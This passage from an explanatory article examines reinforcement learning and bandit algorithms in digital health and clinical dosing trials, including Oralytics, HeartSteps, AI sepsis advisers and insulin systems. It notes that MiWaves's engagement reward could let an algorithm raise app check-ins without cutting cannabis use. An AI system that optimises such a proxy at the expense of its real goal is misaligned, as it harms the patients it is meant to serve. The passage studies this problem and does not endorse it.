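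A micro-randomised trial repeats this randomisation for every participant at every decision point. In the first HeartSteps trial, an app could send 37 sedentary adults a suggestion to be active at five points a day for 42 days. It sent one with probability 0.6 at each of the 7,770 decision points (*Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials*, 2018). The trial mainly tested whether a suggestion increased physical activity over the next 30 minutes (*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, 2021). Klasnja and colleagues reported in 2019 that a suggestion raised the step count by 14% on average. The effect was 66% at the start and faded over the following weeks. A trial that randomised each person only once would have had trouble detecting this pattern with 37 people.

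Randomisation doesn't solve every problem from the earlier sections. A micro-randomised trial estimates the short-term effect of one action, given whatever the participant received before. To estimate the results of a quite different policy over 140 decisions, analysts would still have to multiply 140 ratios. If no action has a probability above 0.8, even the most likely sequence has a probability of at most about 3 in 100 trillion. Randomisation also doesn't prevent missing outcomes when annoyed participants stop wearing their trackers.

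### How a bandit learns during the trial

With fixed probabilities, researchers learn which messages work only after the trial. A contextual bandit changes the probabilities as data arrive. It is named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because a gambler facing several machines has to find out which pays best while spending as little as possible on the others. "Contextual" means that the best choice may depend on the person's current state. Unlike full reinforcement learning, a bandit doesn't model how today's action will change tomorrow's state.

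Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, describe a bandit called Oralytics, which decides twice a day whether to send a prompt about toothbrushing. Each participant has a toothbrush with sensors and uses the system for 70 days, so Oralytics makes 140 decisions per participant. The state includes the time of day, brushing over the past week, the number of recent prompts, and whether the participant opened the app the day before.

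Oralytics uses a version of Thompson sampling. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over β, a set of numbers that describe how the effect of a prompt depends on features of the state, f(s). The estimated benefit of a prompt in state s is f(s)ᵀβ. In its standard form, Thompson sampling sends a prompt with probability

$$\pi(s) = P\left(f(s)^{\top}\beta > 0 \mid \text{data so far}\right)$$

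which is the probability, on current evidence, that the prompt helps. Suppose the algorithm's estimate for some state is a gain of 5 seconds with a standard deviation of 10. It then sends a prompt 69% of the time. If later data leave the estimate at 5 seconds but reduce the standard deviation to 3, the figure rises to 95%. Exploration therefore decreases as the evidence grows.

Oralytics updates this distribution every Sunday using the data from all participants so far. It pools their data because 140 noisy observations per person are too few to learn from separately. The reward is brushing quality minus a penalty for prompting someone who has already had many prompts. This penalty partly makes up for the bandit's inability to plan ahead. Before the trial, the team tested candidate algorithms on simulated users. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (*Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for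 Digital Interventions*, 2022) explain that their earlier data included no prompts, so they had to use experts' guesses about how large the effects of prompts might be.

### The price of exploration

Researchers usually set a minimum and a maximum for the probability that a bandit chooses each option, so that both options keep producing data for later analysis. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) describes this method, which is called clipping.

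A drawback of clipping is that the system must sometimes choose the option it currently rates as worse. Researchers can calculate the minimum expected number of these choices in advance. If the system keeps its probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, it has at least a 20% chance of making such a choice at each decision, so over 140 decisions the expected number is at least 0.2 × 140, or 28 per person. With limits of 0.1 and 0.9, which the Oralytics team used in simulations, the minimum is 14. Some of these choices will turn out to be better than the algorithm predicted, which is the reason for making them.

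For toothbrushing, this loss is easy to accept. If each wrong choice reduces brushing by 10 seconds, 28 wrong choices reduce it by less than five minutes in total over ten weeks. The participant can also ignore a prompt or delete the app.

The same limits would be unacceptable for the AI Clinician. Over eighteen decisions, patients would receive an average of at least 3.6 doses that the system considered inferior, and at most 1.8% would receive none. If each inferior dose raised the risk of death by one percentage point and the effects added up, 36 more patients in every 1,000 would die than if the system had always given the better dose. The reward would also arrive too late. Oralytics can use this week's brushing to improve next week's prompts, but a sepsis policy cannot learn from a patient's 90-day survival while that patient is still in intensive care.

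In an ordinary randomised trial in intensive care, half the patients may get the treatment that proves worse, but each group follows a plan that doctors consider reasonable from start to finish. A policy that randomises every four hours could combine acceptable doses into a course no doctor would order. For example, it could jump between no vasopressor and the highest dose, a pattern that worried Jia and colleagues. REMAP-CAP, an international trial in severe pneumonia, uses a more cautious design. It assigns more new patients to the treatments that are doing better, but it randomises whole treatments that doctors already use, not each dose.

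### One baby in the control group

Adaptive allocation is most appealing when the stakes are high, because fewer patients get the worse treatment. But it can also weaken the evidence, as it did in a trial of ECMO in newborns with severe respiratory failure that Bartlett and colleagues published in 1985.

The team used a "play-the-winner" rule, which can be pictured as an urn that starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional care. A random draw decides each baby's treatment. If the baby survives, the researchers add a ball for the same treatment, and if the baby dies, they add one for the other. The first baby got ECMO and survived. The second got conventional care and died. The urn then held three ECMO balls and one for conventional care, and each further survivor on ECMO added another ECMO ball. All the remaining babies received ECMO and survived.

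All eleven babies on ECMO survived, and the one baby on conventional care died. If the treatments had been equally good and exactly one of the twelve babies was bound to die, there would have been a 1 in 12 chance that it was the one on conventional care. This calculation ignores the trial's unusual way of assigning treatments, and statisticians who tried to account for it reached very different answers. If the baby on conventional care had survived, the trial would have provided no evidence for ECMO.

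A second American trial, published by O'Rourke and colleagues in 1989, randomised babies equally until four had died in one group, then gave everyone the other treatment. In the first phase, four of ten babies died on conventional care and none of nine died on ECMO. In the second phase, one of twenty babies on ECMO died. Many doctors were still unconvinced. British researchers then ran a trial with conventional randomisation and reported in 1996 that 30 of 93 babies assigned to ECMO had died, compared with 54 of 92 assigned to conventional care. They stopped recruiting early because the benefit was clear.

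The 1985 trial had therefore favoured the right treatment, and supporters of adaptive allocation can reasonably cite the 54 deaths in the later control group. But the adaptive design protected patients in the first trial while leaving too little evidence to persuade other hospitals. The trial's 100% survival rate on ECMO was also a poor guide to results in Britain, where 32% of babies on ECMO died. Clipping is used because a minimum probability for each treatment produces more controls, but in this trial each extra control would have been a baby at high risk of dying.

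### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

More patients would have helped the 1985 trial, but some problems with adaptive data remain in trials of any size. Suppose two messages are equally good, but one does badly at first by chance. The algorithm then rarely sends it, so there is little new data to correct the bad start. A message that does well at first by chance gets sent more, and its average soon falls to its true level. Averages from a bandit therefore tend to be too low, and their errors don't follow the bell curve that ordinary confidence intervals assume.

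Pooling makes this worse because one participant's response affects how the algorithm treats everyone else, so the participants' data are no longer independent. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) shows how severe the effect can be. In its first example, each person faces two decisions. A prompt has no effect at the first decision and lowers the reward by 0.25 at the second, perhaps because people have grown tired of prompts. The algorithm sends the first prompt at random, then compares the average rewards with and without it. At the second decision, it favours whichever option did better.

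Since the first prompt has no effect, luck decides which option wins. Suppose the algorithm then uses the winner 95% of the time. The average reward over the two decisions is about −0.119 if prompting wins, because 95% of people then get the harmful second prompt, and about −0.006 if not prompting wins, because only 5% do. With 100,000 participants, an ordinary 95% interval would extend only about 0.004 either way. Two teams could therefore run the same trial on the same population and publish precise results that contradict each other. Neither interval would contain −0.0625, the average over many repetitions of the trial.

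In the second example, the benefit of treatment follows a curve, but both the algorithm and the later analysis fit a straight line. The estimated coefficient for the treatment effect is then positive in some repetitions of the trial and negative in others. Increasing the number of participants from 100,000 to a million barely reduces this variation.

The main cause is the sudden switch from one option to the other when the estimated effect crosses zero. Zhang and colleagues recommend algorithms whose probabilities change gradually, and they prove that many common estimates then converge to the right value as the trial grows. In the first example, such an algorithm would keep the probability close to 0.5 in any large trial, because the estimated effect would be close to zero. Oralytics replaces the switch in Thompson sampling with a smooth curve for this reason. *reBandit* (2024) describes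 MiWaves, a system that aims to reduce cannabis use and combines the same kind of smooth curve with clipping.

Researchers still need to calculate correct margins of error. Some weight each observation according to the probability of the action taken, which can make the estimate follow a bell curve again. Others use a standard error formula that accounts for participants influencing one another through the algorithm. Both approaches require the team to save the probability behind every decision. Their guarantees are for large trials, but most phone trials have been small.

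### What HeartSteps and Oralytics found

Later versions of HeartSteps show how hard it can be to run even a simple experiment as planned. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes the second version, in which a bandit controlled walking suggestions at five points a day for 90 days. A separate algorithm decided when to send messages to interrupt long periods of sitting. It was supposed to send an average of 1.5 messages a day, spread evenly over the moments when a person was sedentary and available. But it had to choose the probability of sending a message at each moment before it knew how long the person would sit, and therefore how many such moments there would be. If it had known that a four-hour block with a target of 0.5 messages would contain 20 of them, it could have used a probability of 0.025 at each.

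In *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm*, Meng, Dempsey and colleagues (2025) analysed 82 participants from the second and third versions of HeartSteps. They concluded that the algorithm met its targets on average but not for every individual. A server fault between February and April 2020 had caused the loss of 1,893 participant-days of data. The system had also recorded whether a person was available, but not why someone was unavailable. A message in the previous hour could make a person unavailable, so the algorithm's own actions affected availability, and the analysts couldn't separate this effect from other causes.

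Oralytics ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles. An engineering fault spoiled the data of seven participants. To find out whether the algorithm had learned anything, Trella and colleagues examined its estimates in 16 kinds of situation. They then reran the trial 500 times in simulations where prompts had no effect in the situation being examined. If the real estimates looked like the simulated ones, the apparent learning was probably due to chance.

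The evidence that prompts helped was convincing for evenings when a participant had been brushing for only about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. Prompts seemed not to help on mornings when a participant was brushing for about 100 seconds and had opened the app. In a third situation, the algorithm seemed to have found a benefit, but the simulations showed that chance could easily explain it.

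This is a good test of learning, and developers of other systems should copy it. It doesn't show that Oralytics improved anyone's teeth, because every participant used the system. The simulator also relies on the questionable assumption that a prompt's effect is always zero or positive. The team considered it nonsensical that a prompt would make someone brush less, but an irritating app might do that, and these simulations could not represent it.

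### Monitoring a policy that keeps changing

Researchers can run every test on a frozen policy before it treats its first patient, but a policy that updates each week will treat some patients with rules that didn't exist when the trial began. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, point out that researchers can validate such an algorithm only after the trial ends, so they have to monitor it while the trial runs.

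In *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) sort problems into three levels. Red problems affect participants or destroy important data, for example when someone gets far too many prompts. Yellow problems stop the algorithm from learning or choosing actions properly. Green problems only need to be recorded so that analysts can allow for them later.

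Each team also decided beforehand what the system would do if something failed. Every morning, Oralytics prepared a schedule of prompts for the rest of each participant's 70 days. If the phone couldn't get a new schedule, it used the last one it had received. If the service couldn't build a schedule properly, it chose each action with probability 0.5. Oralytics stored faulty data but did not learn from them.

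The Oralytics trial needed all of these fallbacks. Its service went down in November 2023 and again in January 2024, affecting 23 and then 24 participants, whose phones kept using the saved schedules. In the MiWaves trial, which had 122 participants, staff removed some fraudulent accounts on the first day without updating the algorithm's list of participants. As a result, one person received the action meant for another. The engineers fixed this within a day. The checks for too many prompts and for probabilities outside the limits found no problems in either trial.

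For a phone message, these are minor incidents. An insulin pump that gave one patient another's dose could kill someone, and choosing at random whether to give insulin would not be an acceptable fallback. The monitoring also has a gap, because the 2026 guidelines define failures of learning as technical faults, such as corrupted data, and exclude problems such as a poor starting point or a change in the population. A learning system that had no technical faults but learned something harmful might therefore not trigger any alert.

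### Does learning beat a simpler system?

Exploration is justified only if the resulting policy is better than one that doesn't learn. Several randomised trials are relevant, but they compare different things.

The pain trial by Piette and colleagues (2022) involved 278 people with chronic back pain, most of them veterans. The standard group had ten weekly 45-minute phone sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. In the other group, an algorithm used each patient's step counts and reports of how much pain interfered with daily life to choose each week between a 45-minute call, a 15-minute call and recorded feedback from the therapist. After three months, disability in this group was no worse than with standard care by the trial's criterion, although therapists had spent less than half as much time. After six months, 37% of this group had a meaningful reduction in disability, compared with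 19% of the standard group. This is one of the best results in the field because these outcomes matter to patients. But the trial had no group with a fixed mixture of long and short calls, so it can't show how much of the reduction in therapist time required learning.

*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports the REINFORCE trial, in which 60 people with diabetes used electronic pill bottles. Adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher among those who received messages chosen by an algorithm than among those who received none. The confidence interval ran from 1.7 to 27.1 points, so the benefit could be trivial or very large. Because the control group got no messages, the trial can't show how much of the difference came from the algorithm's learning and how much from being reminded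 at all.

Two trials did include random messages as a comparison. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* describes DIAMANTE, a 24-week trial in people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. Daily steps rose by 19% in the group sent messages chosen by reinforcement learning, and by less than 4% in both the group sent random messages and the group sent a weekly mood message. This favours learning, though the analysis included only 168 people.

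A much larger trial was less encouraging. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users and analysed 7,711. Participants got no nudges, random nudges, nudges based on a survey of what kept them from exercising, or nudges chosen by a bandit algorithm. After one month, the bandit group was walking 218 more steps a day than the random group. After two months, it was walking 210 more than the group without nudges, but its advantages over the random and survey groups were not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues conclude that the adaptive approach outperformed fixed rules. The one-month result supports this, but the two-month result, which they had chosen in advance as the main one, does not.

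It is also unclear how much the bandit explored. The report states that the bandit chose a random nudge with probability ε and that ε was 0.7 or 0.8, but also that a lower ε means more exploration. If the first statement is right, most nudges in the bandit group were random, which could explain why its results were so close to the random group's. If the second is right, the bandit mostly used what it had learned, and this achieved little by the second month.

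A smaller study, *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, has a similar inconsistency. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) write that their system learned from past records without exploring on patients, but also that it occasionally tried alternative exercises. Median leakage episodes among 16 men fell from seven to four a day over three months. Incontinence often improves in the months after prostate surgery, and there was no control group, so the study can't show that the system helped. Researchers who randomise treatment should at least report the probabilities they used, as they would report the dose of a drug.

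### When the reward is not health

Bandits need quick feedback, so developers usually reward them for patients' behaviour, such as brushing time, step counts and adherence. These measures are all plausibly linked to health, but the strength of the link varies. A few hundred extra steps a day might help someone who keeps them up for years, but they are weak evidence about the health of someone who returns to old habits when the messages stop.

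The reward in MiWaves is further from its goal, which is to reduce cannabis use. Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, explain that the algorithm gets 0 points if the participant ignores the app and up to 3 points if the participant completes a check-in and uses the app's suggestions. The trial rests on the assumption that people who engage more will use less cannabis. But the algorithm gets at least 2 points when a participant reports cannabis use in a check-in, and none when a participant has stopped using cannabis and no longer opens the app. An algorithm could therefore learn to increase check-ins without reducing cannabis use.

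A behavioural reward can miss harm for the same reason. If a walking suggestion leads to a fall, the step count may drop for a few days, but the algorithm can't distinguish this from a drop caused by a bad cold or a tracker left at home. Rare injuries would also hardly affect the average reward, so researchers have to record them separately and decide in advance how many would stop the trial.

Zhao describes the resulting imbalance across the field, in which phone studies often randomise but measure short-term behaviour, while studies of hospital treatment use outcomes that matter but rarely randomise. The Oralytics team planned to address this in its next trial, which would randomly assign people to usual dental care with or without the app and compare their overall dental health at the end.

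## The view that only a randomised trial of the system in use is enough

Many clinicians and trial statisticians think nobody should call a treatment policy safe without a randomised trial comparing people who have the whole system with people who don't, as the next Oralytics trial would. Installing an adviser changes how a hospital's doctors and nurses work, and the dose a patient receives depends on whether staff notice the advice, believe it and have time to act on it. Records and simulators leave all of this out. A trial assigns the system to patients or hospitals at random, so the groups differ only by chance in everything else that affects survival, including things nobody records. If their outcomes differ by more than chance can explain, the system caused the difference.

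Trials of prediction models already show that results are hard to guess. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) describes the PROTEUS trial of machine-learning support for reading heart scans as a failure, while the INSPIRE trials of software that helped doctors choose antibiotics had better results. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* cites an alert for acute kidney injury that did well on past data but made outcomes worse in use.

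### The policy that reaches the patient

Suppose a doctor follows the adviser's recommendation with probability p and otherwise chooses the dose she would have chosen alone. If π_e is the adviser's policy and π_b is the doctors' own, the policy that treats the patient is

$$\pi_{joint}(a \mid s) = p(s)\,\pi_e(a \mid s) + (1 - p(s))\,\pi_b(a \mid s)$$

The probability of acceptance, p(s), can vary with the patient's state. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports that five clinicians were sceptical of AI for routine first steps in sepsis but more open to it for complex decisions about fluids and vasopressors. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but such variation matters because the average acceptance rate alone doesn't determine the result.

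A policy might save 30 patients in every 1,000 and kill 10 if doctors always followed it. If doctors followed it for only 20 of these 40 patients, the net gain would depend on which 20. Choosing at random, they would on average save 15 and kill 5, a net gain of 10 lives. If they recognised and rejected all 10 harmful recommendations and followed 20 of the helpful ones, the net gain would be 20. If the harmful doses looked familiar and the helpful ones strange, they might follow all 10 harmful recommendations and only 10 helpful ones, and the net gain would be zero.

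Off-policy evaluation usually estimates the value of the system's policy, π_e, as if doctors always followed it. Statisticians could instead evaluate the joint policy, in which doctors follow the system with probability p and otherwise act as they did before, according to π_b. The weights would then vary less. The ratio at each step becomes 1 − p + p × π_e/π_b, so a patient whose doctor departed from the recommendation keeps some weight instead of dropping to zero. But nobody knows p(s), the value of p in each patient state, until doctors have used the system, and it may depend on facts missing from the record, such as mottled skin that a doctor noticed but didn't chart.

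Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, study the same mixture over a series of decisions. Their basic model has one adherence level for all states, and an extension lets it vary by state or action. They show that even rare departures from the advice can produce much worse results than either the algorithm or current practice alone, because the early steps of a good plan may depend on the later ones.

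For example, an adviser might recommend little fluid in the morning and a vasopressor at noon. Suppose 85% of patients survive if doctors follow both recommendations, and 80% survive under the doctors' usual course of generous fluid and no vasopressor. Little fluid without the vasopressor is dangerous, and only 60% survive. Generous fluid followed by the vasopressor gives 75%. If doctors follow each recommendation 80% of the time, independently, overall survival is

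$$0.64 \times 85\% + 0.16 \times 60\% + 0.16 \times 75\% + 0.04 \times 80\% = 79.2\%$$

The adviser's policy is better than the doctors', but the hospital does slightly worse after installing the adviser. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet propose choosing recommendations that work well given how often clinicians are expected to follow them. This is sensible, but developers can only learn how often clinicians follow the advice by showing it to them.

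### Can doctors catch bad advice?

With an advisory system, the doctor is supposed to be the safeguard. Researchers at Imperial College London have run several experiments on how intensive-care doctors respond to dosing advice. In one, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 doctors each worked through 16 cases on a computer. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, a dose recommended by an AI, or an AI dose with a list of the variables that had influenced it most.

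Seeing the AI dose shifted the average fluid prescription by 90 ml an hour and the average vasopressor prescription by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with no help. Adding an explanation had no measurable further effect. A doctor's experience and attitude to AI did little to predict how closely she would follow the advice, so a hospital couldn't easily estimate p from a staff survey. The experiment can't show whether doctors responded wisely to the advice, because nobody knows the right doses for these patients.

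The simulation study *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* tested this more directly by including advice that experts considered plainly wrong. Thirty-eight doctors each assessed six patients with sepsis in a mock intensive-care room, with a mannequin, a working monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. The researchers invented the AI's recommendations. Four were safe, and two involved extreme overdosing or underdosing, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The doctors said whether they would stop each recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

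The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The study's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that the senior doctor would have rejected the dose. When the nurse argued for the unsafe dose, two junior doctors who had meant to stop it changed their minds.

Clinicians' approval is therefore a useful but unreliable safeguard, since they failed to stop about one gross error in six. Smaller errors would be harder to spot. The conditions were also favourable, because the doctors had no time pressure, they knew that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively, and a third of its recommendations were unsafe, which gave them good reason to be suspicious. If only 1% of recommendations were unsafe and doctors stopped the same proportions of safe and unsafe ones, then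 of every 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Almost every dose they stopped would be safe, and doctors who noticed this might start to check less carefully.

A doctor who rejects advice may still be influenced by it. In the simulation, vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. The larger shift may come from the few doctors who accepted the unsafe doses, or from many who moved part of the way towards them. If many doctors moved part of the way, the formula for the joint policy is too simple, because it assumes that doctors who don't follow the advice act as they would have alone. A trial doesn't need the formula, because it measures what happens to patients however the advice affects their doctors.

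Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, recorded where 19 doctors looked during the simulation. The doctors fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe, compared with 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra attention went to the recommendation, not to the explanations that developers sometimes hope will help doctors recognise bad advice, although the study was too small to rule out a modest difference. Even a perfectly attentive doctor would struggle to judge advice that is unusual but right.

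Doctors themselves want evidence from trials. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), several clinicians who had seen an AI's sepsis recommendations said their trust would depend on evidence of its effect on patients, and they most often suggested a randomised trial. The 86 doctors in the computer experiment rated the importance of trial evidence at 3.33 out of 5 and observational evidence at 3.01, a smaller gap than trialists might expect. However, doctors in the first trial have to use a system that no trial has yet supported. If it does well, later doctors may follow it more often, and the combined policy of doctor and system will then differ from the one the trial tested.

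### The insulin trials

Insulin dosing offers some of the best trial evidence on learned dosing advice. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents RL-DITR, a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. Its developers trained a patient model on the records of inpatients with type 2 diabetes to predict how glucose responds to treatment. The system's policy then learned by trying out doses on this model. The developers also trained the policy to imitate clinicians so that its doses would stay within a reasonable range. The full dataset covered 12,981 patients.

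The team tested RL-DITR in stages. In records from 40 patients, its doses differed from those of an expert panel by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. For 45 patients at another hospital, a panel of experts preferred its plan to the treating doctor's about 64% of the time. Endocrinologists then assessed its advice at the bedside for 20 patients. Finally, it guided the treatment of 16 patients for five days, and their doctors adopted 90.2% of its recommendations. Average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/l between the first and last days. The share of time in the target range rose from 61% to 86%, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood glucose).

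The sequence was careful, and a bad result at any stage could have stopped the project. But the early stages mostly measured how well RL-DITR's doses matched expert opinion, and the final stage had no control group. The patients were in hospital because their glucose was poorly controlled. With hospital meals and closely supervised insulin, many would probably have improved even if a doctor had chosen their doses.

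*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a different adviser, iNCDSS, in 149 adults with type 2 diabetes at three hospitals in China. For five days, 75 patients received doses based on the system's recommendations, and a control group of 74 received doses chosen by senior endocrinologists. Patients wore glucose sensors, but nobody used the readings to choose doses.

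The iNCDSS group spent 76.4% of the time in the target range, compared with 73.6% in the doctors' group. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0. This met the preset criterion for non-inferiority, meaning not worse by an amount that matters, which required the whole interval to be above −6. Because the interval includes zero, the result doesn't show that the system was better than the doctors. No patient in either group had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Similar numbers of patients in each group had less extreme high or low readings, and one patient in the iNCDSS group had a bruise from the sensor.

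This study tested a dosing adviser, iNCDSS, in use, but the adviser was not built with reinforcement learning. Chen, Chen and colleagues built its dosing engine with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and trained and tested it on the records of 3,275 patients (*Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, 2023). This is supervised learning, in which the program learns to reproduce the doses that doctors gave instead of searching for doses that earn more reward. That makes it less surprising that iNCDSS did about as well as senior doctors. The result is encouraging for programs that imitate good practice, but it is only indirect evidence about policies that depart from that practice.

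The trial tested a different system from RL-DITR, though the two are easy to confuse because Shanghai teams with some of the same members developed them for the same job. The evidence from patients treated with the help of RL-DITR still comes from the 16-person study.

Doctors in the iNCDSS trial adopted 752 of 760 recommendations, so p was close to 1 and the trial almost entirely tested the program's own doses. The protocol also required two senior physicians to review the program's dose if a patient's glucose rose above 20 mmol/l or fell below 3 mmol/l. If they disagreed with the dose, the patient would return to ordinary care. A hospital that installed iNCDSS without this review would be using a different intervention from the one tested.

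*A Randomized Clinical Trial for Meal Bolus Decision Using Learning-based Control* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar result for mealtime insulin in 119 adults in Beijing. Patients whose doses came from an algorithm under a doctor's supervision spent 72.4% of the time in range, compared with 71.2% for those whose doctors chose the doses. This met a looser non-inferiority margin of 7.5 percentage points. According to the trial's ISRCTN registry entry, a physician reviewed each suggested dose and could override it. "Learning-based control" is a broader term than reinforcement learning, so this trial isn't clear evidence for reinforcement learning either.

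Zhao notes that most research on learned policies for drug treatment still relies on past records alone. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* is a typical example. It presents a policy, learned from past records, for prescribing herbal medicines. It calls the policy hypothesis-generating and says that it needs prospective validation before routine use.

### How many patients a trial needs

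The absence of severe hypoglycaemia in the iNCDSS group is reassuring, but 75 patients are too few to rule out a fairly high risk. If the true rate of an event is r, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1 - r)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 75 patients the limit is 4%, and for the 16 patients in the RL-DITR study it is about 17%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 patients with no events. If one event occurs, they need about 4,700.

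This rule suits harms that almost never happen without the system. In intensive care, strokes and abnormal heart rhythms also happen without it, so researchers have to compare patients treated with and without the system. Suppose a complication affects 1 in 1,000 patients under usual care and an advisory system doubles the rate. A trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

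Deaths from sepsis are much more common, but a realistic improvement would still be hard to detect. If q₁ and q₂ are the death rates in the two groups, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left[q_1(1-q_1) + q_2(1-q_2)\right]}{(q_1 - q_2)^2}$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For a fall in mortality from 30% to 27%, the formula gives roughly 3,500 patients per group. The iNCDSS team calculated that it needed a total of 142 patients. Fewer were needed because time in range varies on a continuous scale, while the sepsis outcome is only whether each patient survives, and because the team accepted a fairly wide margin.

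A trial needs even more patients if doctors sometimes ignore the advice. If they follow it at random for half the patients and the benefit halves as well, the trial must detect a fall from 30% to 28.5%, which takes about 14,400 patients per group. A negative result from a smaller trial could mean that the doses were no better, or that too few doctors followed them. The distinction may not matter for the hospital's immediate decision, but developers need to know whether to improve the policy or the way its advice is delivered to doctors.

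The sample size also depends on how researchers randomise. A doctor who sees the adviser's doses for one patient may start using similar doses for patients in the control group. Trials of decision support therefore typically randomise hospitals or other groups of clinicians instead of individual patients. But patients in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient from that unit adds less information. With m patients per unit, and a share ρ of the variation in outcomes due to differences between units, researchers must multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 100 patients per unit and a ρ of 0.01, this roughly doubles the sample size to 7,000 patients, or 70 intensive-care units, per group.

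Supporters of evaluation from records can fairly object that few developers could afford such a trial for one policy, let alone for every version. But estimates from records also need enough patients, and one that depends on 25 matching patients can't detect a three-percentage-point difference in mortality either. Trialists can also point out that a hospital that installs an adviser everywhere is still experimenting on its patients, but without a control group. A hospital that plans to introduce the adviser gradually can choose at random which units start first and compare them with those still waiting.

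### The next version and the next hospital

Developers update software far more often than anyone could repeat a trial of this size. Chen and Oberst ask how much a completed trial can show about a new model. The old outcomes are informative when the new model gives a patient the same output as a model in the trial. When the output is new for that kind of patient, the trial shows only that the outcome lies between the worst and the best possible.

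If developers raise a sepsis alarm's threshold after a trial, the alarm alerts fewer patients, and the trial includes similar patients with and without alerts. If they lower the threshold, the alarm alerts some patients whose risk was too low for an alert in either trial group, so the trial provides no evidence about how alerts affect them.

Suppose version 2 of a system gives the same output as version 1 for 90% of patients, and 80% of those patients survived in the trial. If doctors trust the two versions equally, overall survival under version 2 could be anywhere from 72%, if all of the other 10% die, to 82%, if they all live. This ten-point range is more than three times the benefit that the hypothetical sepsis trial was designed to detect.

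Chen and Oberst analyse systems that give one output per patient. Their analysis would be harder to apply to dosing policies, because small differences between versions accumulate over a patient's doses. If two versions agree on 99% of doses, independently for each dose, they agree on all eighteen doses for about 83% of patients. The same reasoning then leaves a range of about 17 percentage points.

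Doctors who have seen many false alarms may stop trusting the system and ignore a correct one, so a patient's outcome can depend on the system's overall performance as well as its output for that patient. Chen and Oberst assume that, for any given output, better overall performance never makes a patient's outcome worse. This is plausible for an alarm but less so for a dosing adviser, because doctors may check an accurate adviser less carefully and miss more of its remaining errors.

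Researchers can check for this problem if a trial includes two models of different quality. They compare patients for whom both models gave the same output, and if those patients do worse with the better model, the assumption is false. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend testing several models in one trial. In a sepsis trial, each additional group could require thousands more patients, but this might be cheaper than running a new trial after every update.

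When a system moves to another hospital, the doctors' own policy and the probability that they follow its advice both change. A system that corrects a habit of giving too much fluid will help little where doctors have already dropped it. Patients differ as well. The iNCDSS trial took place in specialist endocrinology wards, and Ying and colleagues note that it did not cover patients with high glucose caused by the stress of illness, those receiving medical nutrition support or those taking corticosteroids. Many intensive-care patients fall into at least one of these groups. Zhao recommends tying every claim about a policy to the site, population, workflow and study design, and to the system's authority to act.

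### The evidence ladder

Zhao's "evidence ladder" offers a compromise between relying on records and going straight to a trial. It has six rungs, and the higher ones depend on the lower ones without replacing them. The last column of the table applies each rung to a sepsis adviser.

| Rung | Question | Evidence for a sepsis adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem reflect clinical reality? | Clinicians agree that the reward, the possible doses and the four-hour interval make sense |
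| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Similar patients received the recommended doses, and the data include doctors' main reasons for choosing them |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Several off-policy estimates favour it, with an adequate effective sample size |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | It holds across patient groups, with other rewards and with some unmeasured confounding |
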